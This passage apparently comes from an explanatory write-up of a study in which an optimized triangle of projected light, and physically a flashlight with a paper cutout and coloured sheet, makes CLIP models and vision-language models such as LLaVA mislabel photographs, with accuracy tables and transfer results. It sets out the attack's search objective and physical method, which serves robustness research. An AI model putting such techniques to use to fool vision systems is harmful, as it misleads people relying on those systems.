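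$$\log p_{\text{true}} - H(p)$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the correct label and $H(p)$, the entropy, is large when the scores are spread over many labels. The search was therefore non-targeted. It tested 50 triangles per round for up to 200 rounds, or at most about 10,000 for each picture. By its size limit, the triangle could cover no more than about 5% of a square picture.

Most of the tests were digital. Zhao and colleagues added the triangles to 300 photographs and had four versions of CLIP label each one from a list of 80 labels. CLIP turns pictures and words into lists of numbers and picks the label whose numbers best match the picture's. The table gives the percentage of photographs labelled correctly, with two earlier lighting attacks for comparison.

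| Model | No attack | Imitated natural light | Earlier relighting attack | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 94% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 97% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 97% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 93% | 51% | 11% |

The imitation of natural light hardly affected the models, which suggests that broad training helps with ordinary lighting. That training did not protect them against a triangle chosen to cause an error. The comparison did not include a randomly placed triangle of the same size, which would have shown how much the search contributed to the errors.

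The altered photographs also misled models that the search had not used. With GPT-4 grading the answers, one version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, fell from 64% to 26% correct, and OpenFlamingo fell from 45% to 3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the light may affect larger models less when they write captions, but the evidence is mixed. A version of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters lost 22 points, while the smaller InstructBLIP, with 4.1 billion, lost 17.

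These digital results probably overstate what light can do. The simulated triangle is half transparent and can have any colour, so a dark one can darken a white wall, which a real lamp cannot do.

For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues calculated a triangle from a video frame of the unlit scene, cut its shape out of paper, and placed the cutout and a coloured plastic sheet in front of a flashlight. They filmed everyday objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. In the successful examples, one model described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and other models misidentified a backpack as a vase or a computer mouse as a remote control.

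The share of misclassified frames is reported only for individual examples, so the flashlight test does not give an overall success rate. It does show that the models' ranking against digital triangles was a poor guide to their ranking against the flashlight. EVA-CLIP had resisted the digital triangles best and OpenAI CLIP worst, but under the flashlight EVA-CLIP had one of the higher error rates and OpenAI CLIP one of the lower ones.

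The tested models were some years old in 2026, and the strongest current ones may respond differently. Zhao and colleagues did not test any defences. A useful next experiment would be to apply adversarial training to one of these models and then calculate new triangles for the retrained version. This would test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, which the SLAP tests did not do.
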